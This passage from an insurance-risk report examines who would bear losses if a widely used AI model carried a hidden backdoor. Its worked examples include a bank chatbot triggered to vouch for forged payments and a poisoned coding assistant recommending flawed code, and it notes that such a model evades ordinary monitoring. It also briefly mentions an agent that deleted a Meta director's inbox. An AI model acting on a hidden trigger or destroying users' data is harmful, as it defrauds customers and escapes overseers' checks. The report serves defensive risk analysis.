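Now suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from a single event that hits every firm at once. That event has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year, and each firm also has a separate 0.5% risk of its own. The expected total is still about $100 million. But ρ is now about 0.5, and because the formula multiplies it by 9,999, the standard deviation rises to about $700 million. In one year out of 200, on average, the firms together lose about $10 billion.

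In the other 199 years the total is only about $50 million, so an insurer relying on losses from those years would estimate the risk at half its true size. An insurer with 20 years of records has about a 90% chance of never having seen the shared event.

The event need not hit everyone. The next table keeps each firm's yearly risk the same and changes how many firms one event reaches.

| Firms hit by one shared event | How often it happens | Loss from the event | Standard deviation of the yearly total |
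|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Once in 200 years | $10 billion | About $700 million |
| 1,000 | Once in 20 years | $1 billion | About $220 million |
| 100 | Once in 2 years | $100 million | About $50 million |

An insurer could absorb losses from the events in the last row much as it absorbs losses from bad weather. People who disagree about whether AI can cause a catastrophe mostly disagree about which row is closest to the truth.

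*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) models a related effect within firms that let AI standardise the information behind their decisions. In the model, average decision errors fall by 38%, but the worst quarterly losses rise by 56%. A manager who watched only the average would conclude that the AI had made the firm safer. Because these results come from a model rather than company accounts, the direction of the changes deserves more attention than the percentages.

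### The dispute over single points of failure

In spring 2025, Guy Carpenter analysts doubted that AI alone is a single point of failure, the term catastrophe modellers use for a shared technology whose failure could disrupt the business of many companies. According to CAS, the actuaries' society that reported the session, they based this view on consultations with CyberCube and Cyence, two leading makers of cyber catastrophe models. The two companies often disagree, but both thought AI did not yet reach enough firms, or affect their revenue enough, to qualify.

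Matthew Berninger, of Marsh McLennan's cyber centre, compared a hosted model to a shop. If it closes, customers who depend on it go without, so he accepted that a ChatGPT outage might cause some aggregation. Downloading a model was more like taking something home, along with any backdoor inside it. But he expected AI to matter mainly by helping attackers. Someone who once managed ten attacks a week might manage 100, and these separate attacks might start to resemble a single large event.

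The first of the modellers' two reasons now looks weaker, since more than half of the businesses in Ramp's data pay for AI. The second is still persuasive, because many firms could lose their chatbot for a week and suffer little more than inconvenience.

About a year after the session, CyberCube took a more conditional view. It said the need to model AI as a single point of failure depends on how deeply firms build AI into critical functions, according to Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks*. An assistant that drafts emails would probably not count as one, but a system that makes decisions or controls operations might. Gallagher Re, a rival of Guy Carpenter, is more worried, warning in a white paper that flaws in widely used models could cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher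 Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

A backdoor would not hit every firm, even among customers of one provider. The provider sells several models, and Ramp reports that some companies now make cheaper ones the default for their staff. Firms also use different versions, write their own instructions and give the model different documents to search, and some check its answers.

Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 firms pay the affected provider. Half of them use the poisoned model, a quarter of those use it for work in which the trigger comes up, and a fifth of that group act on the answers unchecked. The number of firms that suffer a loss is then

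4,000 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 100

With these invented fractions, the event belongs in the last row of the table. But multiplying the fractions can give a misleading result if the attacker chooses the trigger well. Banks ask similar questions, follow similar rules and may buy the same software, so a trigger common in payment work could reach a large share of them. Losses could then hit many firms in one industry at once, even if they were rare across the whole economy.

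### Outages as evidence

Many firms have already lost a shared service on the same day. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them one at a time. In October 2025 a fault in one group of Amazon data centres in Virginia disrupted many online services for much of a day. Both failures came from suppliers that many firms trusted and could not quickly replace, though neither started with AI.

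On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people. An office that used one chatbot website as a backup for the other could have lost both, even though different companies had built the models.

These cases are good evidence of shared dependence but poor evidence of what a poisoned model would do. An outage affects nearly every customer who tries to use the service, whereas a backdoor affects only those who trigger it, so outages overstate the danger in that respect. But everybody knows when a service has stopped. Firms can switch to something else, the supplier starts repairs, and the direct loss largely stops growing once the service returns. In this respect outages understate the danger, because corrupted answers can accumulate unnoticed for months.

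Most monitoring raises an alarm when a system slows down or stops responding, but a poisoned chatbot would keep responding at normal speed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI is reshaping enterprise resiliency* says, "Absence of an alert is not evidence of integrity," and recommends keeping records that connect each action to the model, prompt, retrieved source and tool behind it. Such records would not expose a backdoor by themselves, but they would let firms work out which decisions it had affected.

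### Second models and slower updates

A fallback model is most useful when the main one stops. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes what the insurer Allianz calls "AI-dependency loss", in which a problem unrelated to AI lasts longer or costs more because the firm relies heavily on AI and has little to fall back on. A second model reduces this loss if the firm has tested it in advance.

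Switching models can work at short notice, as it did when Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to EY. But skilled engineers doing an investigation can adapt to a new model more easily than a bank can move its whole help desk, with its instructions, connections and tests. Still, 28% of participants' organisations in the small survey by Plexal and GCSCC had changed suppliers over trust or compliance problems.

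A second model protects better against poisoning as a check than as a spare. A firm that only keeps it ready will go on using the poisoned model, because it won't know it should switch. If the firm sends important questions to both models and has a person review disagreements, a backdoor in one will often show up. The research on shared mistakes doesn't undermine this much when the second model doesn't have the backdoor, since it would usually answer normally. But as Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* argues, adding more agents can't catch a flaw that all of them have.

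The checking model should also come from another developer. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It often overrated models from its own company even more. Running two models costs more, and somebody has to read the harmless disagreements between them, so firms will probably reserve the method for payments, medical advice and similar cases.

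Staged adoption limits how many firms use a new model before anyone has had much experience with it. A provider might give an update to 5% of customers for a week, or firms might agree to adopt it on different dates. This works well for obvious faults. In the earlier example, a trigger in one of every 1,000 conversations led to 1,200 reports a week, so a 5% trial would still produce about 60. A trigger in one of every 100,000 led to only 12, so the trial would produce fewer than one. The provider would then release the model to everyone without having discovered the backdoor.

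Staggering the dates on which firms update still helps somewhat in that case, because a backdoor in the newest version reaches fewer firms until the others adopt it. But firms that update late also get security fixes late, and the older version may contain the same backdoor.

### Supervision of critical suppliers

Financial regulators have begun to supervise some suppliers directly, because one supplier's failure could affect many banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the European supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical and examine how they manage their risks. The criteria for designation include how many important financial firms rely on the supplier, whether they use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

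The authorities published their first list in November 2025. It named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google also develops leading AI models, but it was listed as a cloud supplier, and supervising a cloud service doesn't necessarily mean examining the training data of every model sold through it.

The Act also requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, including subcontractors behind important services. The register could show a bank that two of its vendors use the same model, if the vendors name the model's provider and keep the entry up to date. Regulators could combine the registers to see whether hundreds of banks rely on one model through different products, which no single bank could see from its own records.

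The UK has a separate regime for "critical third parties", with rules that took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers it covers. By January 2026 it had designated none, and a parliamentary committee was pressing it to act on AI and cloud providers. The Treasury can still add companies, and the European authorities revise their own list every year.

Designation would let regulators ask an AI company how it protects its weights, tests its updates and warns its customers. But the company itself has no test for hidden triggers, and designation would not provide one. Both regimes exist to protect the financial system, so a model that ran the help desks of 10,000 online shops but hardly any banks would probably not qualify.

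## How large the losses could be and who would pay

Nobody has confirmed a poisoning attack on a widely used chatbot, so nobody has measured what one costs. The closest comparisons are two events in which one supplier's software update hit thousands of firms at once.

### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malware in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. The malware, NotPetya, spread through company networks and wiped the computers it reached, including those of the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. In July 2024, a CrowdStrike update accidentally crashed computers but did not destroy their data.

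The White House estimated the total cost of NotPetya. Parametrix, an outage-modelling company, counted CrowdStrike losses only at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. CyberCube estimated the insured CrowdStrike losses for the whole market.

| | NotPetya | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | About $10 billion | $5.4 billion at the companies counted |
| Insured loss | More than $3 billion | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion |
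| Main costs | Lost data, new computers, weeks of lost business | Hours or days of lost business, repairs |
| Time until victims noticed | Minutes or hours | Minutes |

Insurers paid roughly 30% of the losses from NotPetya, and Parametrix expected them to pay 10% to 20% of the losses it counted from the CrowdStrike outage. Cyber policies often cover an outage only after it has lasted several hours, and many large companies agree to bear the first few million dollars of a loss.

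A poisoned chatbot would also reach firms in many industries through a supplier they trusted. But most of the cost in both events came from computers that stopped working, whereas firms using a poisoned chatbot would stay open and lose money gradually through bad answers. If the provider discovered the backdoor and withdrew the model, firms that relied on it could then face an outage while also having to check the answers it had already given.

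### What a catastrophe model needs

Insurers use catastrophe models for events too rare to estimate from their own claims. CyberCube's model has three main parts, which Guy Carpenter and CyberCube described in November 2024. Frequency is how often an event happens, footprint is which companies it affects, and severity is how much each of them loses. In simplified form, the average yearly loss is

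E = Σᵢ fᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of event i, and sᵢⱼ is the loss to firm j in that event's footprint. For each event in a long list of possible events, the model adds up the losses and multiplies the sum by the event's frequency.

Modellers can estimate hurricane losses using records of past storms and of the buildings in their path. They have no record of how often AI models are poisoned, and only partial information about who would be affected. They also lack a good measure of severity. They can estimate the cost of an outage from its length and a firm's revenue, but the cost of corrupted answers depends on what people asked and what they did next.

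If an attack happens once every 20 to 500 years, affects 100 to 10,000 firms, and costs each firm $10,000 to $1 million, the average yearly loss could be anything from $2,000 to $500 million. The three input ranges are invented, but little evidence exists to narrow them.

In their 2024 paper, Guy Carpenter and CyberCube studied AI as a tool for hackers, using a ransomware campaign and the Equifax data breach as examples. They wrote that AI as a single point of failure was "a complex topic that requires more research". CyberCube had already included generative AI in its model of everyday losses, but was still deciding when failures of AI itself would be serious enough to include in its catastrophe model.

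CyberCube published a framework for that work in 2026. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort AI losses into six "event families":

1. Legal problems that arise from an AI's design or training data.
2. Bad output that a person then acts on.
3. Bad decisions that the AI carries out itself.
4. Physical harm.
5. Attacks that use AI to exploit people or machines.
6. Failures in the AI supply chain.

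The framework puts the poisoning of a foundation model in its sixth family, alongside outages and withdrawn models. The fifth family also includes poisoned training data, which fits an attack on one firm's own model. The sixth fits mass losses better, because an attack could affect every user of a model at once. However, a claims handler would first see a wrong answer or a bad payment, which looks like the second or third family. An insurer that sorted its claims by what went wrong at each customer could miss their common cause.

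The framework does not estimate losses. Its only incident for the sixth family is the temporary withdrawal of an Anthropic model, which made the model unavailable but did not corrupt its answers. Laux and colleagues also explain why the footprint is hard to map. An outside scan may show that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for, and questionnaire answers soon go out of date.

### The $100 billion scenario

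Trout, Koyejo and colleagues gave a much larger figure in July 2026. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they warn that an AI disaster causing about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. The $100 billion is the starting point of their worst case, and they do not present it as the expected cost of any particular attack. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes it as a risk scenario rather than a forecast.

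Loss estimates in the trillions depend on how people might react. Insurers could withdraw cover, firms could stop adopting AI, regulators could tighten the rules and investors could pull out. The precedent is the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers more than $40 billion and led them to restrict terrorism cover until governments stepped in. This shows that withdrawing cover can do wider damage, but not that a poisoned chatbot would lead insurers to withdraw it.

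The $100 billion is about ten times the cost of NotPetya. Losses would reach that total if 10,000 firms lost an average of $10 million each, or if a million firms lost an average of $100,000 each. If insurers paid the same 10% to 30% as in the two earlier events, their share would be $10 billion to $30 billion. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear losses in the low tens of billions, though with difficulty. Firms and their customers would bear the other $70 billion to $90 billion.

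Their second widely quoted figure is that more than 90% of insurers' exposure is in silent cover, meaning policies that neither name AI nor exclude it. They take it from another source, where it refers to AI agents as of March 2026, while PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) applies it to AI in general. Either way, the total exposure is unknown, so the figure shows that insurers have priced little of the risk but not how much they could lose.

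Cristian Trout and three of his co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. The other co-authors come mostly from universities, research groups, insurers and brokers, and include one researcher each from Anthropic and OpenAI. The listed authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim.

Some people in the insurance industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI policies. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that businesses can't adopt AI unless somebody has quantified and managed the risk. His argument explains why customers might want AIUC's product, but it doesn't support the $100 billion figure. A better reply, which Rosanes attributes to the report, is that existing policies leave insurers and customers unsure who would pay. Other researchers have found the same uncertainty.

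### Pricing an event with no record

Gen Re, a reinsurer, argues that nobody can put a probability on the largest AI events. It illustrates this with two urns, an idea from Daniel Ellsberg. Each urn holds 20 marbles. In the first, one marble is amber, so the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20 and anybody can work out a fair bet. In the second, nobody knows how many are amber. Ordinary ransomware is like the first urn because insurers see it every year, while a poisoned model that thousands of firms share is like the second.

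No confirmed event has occurred in the nearly four years since ChatGPT was released, but that record is too short to settle how likely one is. Even if the yearly chance were 50%, four years would pass without an event about 6% of the time.

Gen Re suggests calculating the most an insurer could owe. In its example, an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies that each pay up to $2 million, and collects $150 million a year in premiums. The software teams of 4,000 customers use the same AI coding assistant, which an attacker has poisoned so that it recommends code with a hidden flaw. The most the insurer could owe is 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion. If the policies paid no more than $100,000 each for losses from a shared software supplier, the maximum would fall to $400 million. Neither figure is an estimate of what the attack would cost.

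This approach is sound, but the insurer still has to consider probability when deciding how much of its premiums to set aside for the $400 million. The table shows the average yearly cost, assuming an attack would make every affected policy pay its maximum.

| Chance of an attack each year | Average yearly cost without the lower limit | Average yearly cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $8 million | $0.4 million |
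| 1 in 100 | $80 million | $4 million |
| 1 in 10 | $800 million | $40 million |

If an insurer expected an attack once in 100 years but the true rate was once in ten, it could survive the mistake with the lower limit. Without that limit, its average cost would be more than five times its premiums. The limit protects the insurer by leaving its customers to bear up to $7.6 billion of the loss.

The $400 million figure also assumes that the insurer knows which customers use the assistant. Gen Re accepts that the calculation is only as complete as the insurer's record of which suppliers its customers share. Without that record, the insurer would have to assume that one event could affect all 10,000 policies, a loss of $1 billion at $100,000 each.

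The wording of the limit could also make it unclear which losses it applies to. The industry's model clause defines a widespread event by the number of outside computer systems it affects, with a suggested minimum of five. Flawed code in thousands of programs would probably meet that definition, but a false answer that persuades a clerk to pay an invoice might not, because the clerk's computer still works normally.

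### From the customer to the provider

Suppose the bank's chatbot in the hypothetical case vouches for forged payment messages, and 2,000 customers lose $5,000 each. The total is $10 million.

The customers would probably seek compensation from the bank first. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its own website, even though a chatbot had produced it. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, but a bank would struggle to argue that it wasn't responsible for its own help desk.

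If the bank repaid its customers, it would then try to recover the money from its software vendor or the model's provider. The provider might reply that the bank had set up the chatbot badly. Even if the bank won that argument, the contract would probably limit what it could recover, because business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If the bank paid $300,000 a year, it would get back 3% of its loss.

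The CrowdStrike outage led to a dispute of this kind. Delta Air Lines said it lost about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a gross negligence claim, which can override such a limit. A bank might make the same argument if an intruder had altered the model through badly protected accounts. The bank's case would be weaker if the provider had copied poisoned pages from the web and no available test would have found the backdoor.

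Some providers promise to defend customers against certain legal claims, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these promises are narrow and mainly cover copyright and similar claims over output. Leung, Zhang and colleagues think providers won't accept open-ended liability for everything their customers build.

People injured by a product may have a claim that doesn't depend on a contract. From December 2026, new EU rules on defective products will cover software, including AI systems. They apply to injury, damaged property and lost data, so a customer who lost only money could not claim under them.

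### Which policy would respond

The bank may have several insurance policies, each written for a different kind of accident.

| Policy | What it mainly covers | Likely dispute after a poisoning attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Intrusions into the firm's systems and the cost of responding | Nobody broke into the bank |
| Crime | Theft and some fraudulent transfers | The customer or employee chose to make the payment |
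| Professional or technology liability | Claims that the firm's service was faulty | Whether using the chatbot was part of that service, and whether the bank was careless |
| General liability | Injury, damaged property and some advertising claims | The customers lost only money |

The bank's recovery also depends on how the insurer counts the losses. Suppose the bank must bear the first $10,000 of each claim and its policy pays up to $2 million in total. If each customer's $5,000 loss is a separate claim, the insurer pays nothing. If all the losses count as one event, it pays $2 million. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers consider stating in advance what ties several losses into one event, so that the bank would at least know how its losses would be counted. Even with $2 million from the insurer and the full amount from the provider, the bank would recover only about $2.3 million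 of its $10 million in losses.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Unclear insurance policies can be expensive. After the NotPetya cyberattack, Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that its insurers had not priced for such an attack. The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the parties later settled.

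Insurers responded to cases like this by rewriting policies to include or exclude cyberattacks explicitly, and they have begun to do the same for AI. Since January 2026, the company that writes standard forms for many US insurers has offered exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. According to Rosanes, insurers can use them to exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. These exclusions wouldn't change much for the bank, because its customers had only lost money, but they could matter a great deal to a clinic whose chatbot told a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

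Other exclusions are broader. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed one for professional and directors' liability that Leung and colleagues call "absolute". Trout and colleagues criticise exclusions for widening the gap in cover, but they also advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks they can't yet insure, including losses from the failure of an outside model provider. A firm could therefore follow every recommendation about controls and still have a new AI policy that excludes a failure that would hit thousands of firms at once.

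In May 2026, Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found eight products whose public materials claimed to cover data poisoning. They treat their counts as upper limits because they relied mostly on marketing and public filings rather than signed policies. None of the 26 covered losses that accumulate across many customers when a shared model fails.

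The existence of eight products that cover poisoning also isn't evidence that insurers have seen many poisoning claims. The same group compared its list with 3,054 recorded AI incidents and found little connection between how often a problem occurred and how many products covered it. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, although the records contained no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

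RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) examines incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. It identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance. But misinformation dominates the incidents, and the lawsuits are mostly about intellectual property, so the evidence is more useful to insurers for copyright disputes than for poisoning. The filings come from the "admitted" market, in which insurers submit their policies to state regulators. Several specialist AI products are sold outside that market, so the filings probably understate how much cover a determined buyer could find.

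Another exclusion could apply if a state backed the attack. According to Gen Re, Lloyd's of London requires standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks and to set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible. Investigators linked the SolarWinds attack to Russia after studying the intruders' tools and activity. Anonymous pages in a training set might leave much less evidence, so whoever had to prove a state's involvement could easily fail.

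### Proving which answers were corrupted

Before any policy disputes matter, the bank has to show that poisoning caused its losses. Suppose a clean version of its chatbot accepts 2% of forged messages by mistake, while the poisoned version accepts 10%. The backdoor is then responsible for

(10 − 2) / 10 = 80%

of the wrong answers, but nothing in a particular answer shows whether it belongs to the 80%. In a civil case, a claimant usually has to show that something is more likely than not. Each customer could meet that standard with the statistics, including the fifth of them whom ordinary errors had misled. If the poisoned version accepted only 3%, the backdoor would explain one wrong answer in three, and none of the customers could win on the statistics alone. A backdoor that worked almost every time would be easier to prove.

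Investigators could get better evidence by asking both versions of the model the original question many times. They would need the exact question, the bank's instructions, any documents the chatbot had retrieved, and a copy of each version. The bank might have kept the first three. If the model was hosted, the provider the bank was suing would have the copies.

Agents make this harder because each action can depend on many earlier ones. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. Even though only one agent and one inbox were involved, reconstructing what the agent had done and why was not straightforward, because the records were sparse and the agent did not always behave the same way.

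A customer without good records may be unable to prove a claim. Insurers need records too, because an insurer relying on an exclusion for failures at the model provider has to prove that the provider's model failed. Trout and colleagues say such exclusions are unenforceable without suitable logs, so insurers have a reason to require firms to keep them.

### Limits, pools, bonds and governments

In the registration statement for its planned share offering, quoted by the National Law Review, Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list every serious risk in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is little guide to how likely a catastrophe is. But it does show that a leading provider doesn't expect to be able to insure itself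 fully.

According to EconoFact, some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. This could work for a dispute of known size, such as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It is less reliable after a poisoning attack, because customers might leave and investors might sell just when the provider needed the money.

Lower limits are the easiest remedy to adopt, since an insurer can write them into its next policies. They protect the insurer from failure, which also protects customers with unrelated claims. But lower limits move the loss without reducing it, as with the $7.6 billion in the coding example. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that excluding AI also wastes insurers' influence, because they could set safety standards as a condition of cover.

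In a pool, many firms or insurers pay into a common fund that covers whichever members suffer a loss. Leung and colleagues expect firms in one industry to try this before larger arrangements appear. A pool of banks could handle ordinary chatbot mistakes well, because the mistakes would affect different members at different times. The pool would struggle if most members used a model that was poisoned, because they would all claim at once.

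Trout and colleagues propose that AI developers form an insurance pool, modelled partly on the one for US nuclear power. Each nuclear operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. Developers in such a pool would have a strong reason to check one another's security, because each would pay for the others' failures. However, the nuclear system spreads the cost over more than 90 reactors, while three providers account for over 80% of AI deployments. After a serious attack on one of the three, the other two would have to pay much of the cost.

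Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined event occurs. Insurers have sold such bonds for cyber losses since 2023, but a bond for AI failures needs an event that everybody can observe. An outage or the withdrawal of a model would be simple to define, but a bond with that trigger might pay out after a harmless outage and pay nothing for months of corrupted answers. Because poisoning can stay hidden, the bond could also expire before anyone discovered the attack.

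A government can cover losses too large for any private fund. Under the US terrorism insurance programme, created in 2002, the Treasury pays 80% of insurers' losses above a deductible, up to a yearly total of $100 billion for the programme. It has never paid a claim, but insurers sell terrorism cover because the programme limits what they could lose. A similar programme for AI might stop insurers from withdrawing after an attack. In Trout's scenario, that withdrawal turns $100 billion in losses into trillions.

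But a public guarantee would give providers and insurers less reason to prevent losses, unless they had to pay a substantial share first. Leung and colleagues think it is the least likely remedy in the near future, since no AI event has yet forced a government to act. Its rules would be especially hard to write for poisoning. The terrorism programme pays only after the Treasury Secretary certifies that an attack took place. Under a similar rule, an official would have to distinguish poisoning from a model's ordinary errors, possibly long after the first losses, while the affected firms waited for the money.
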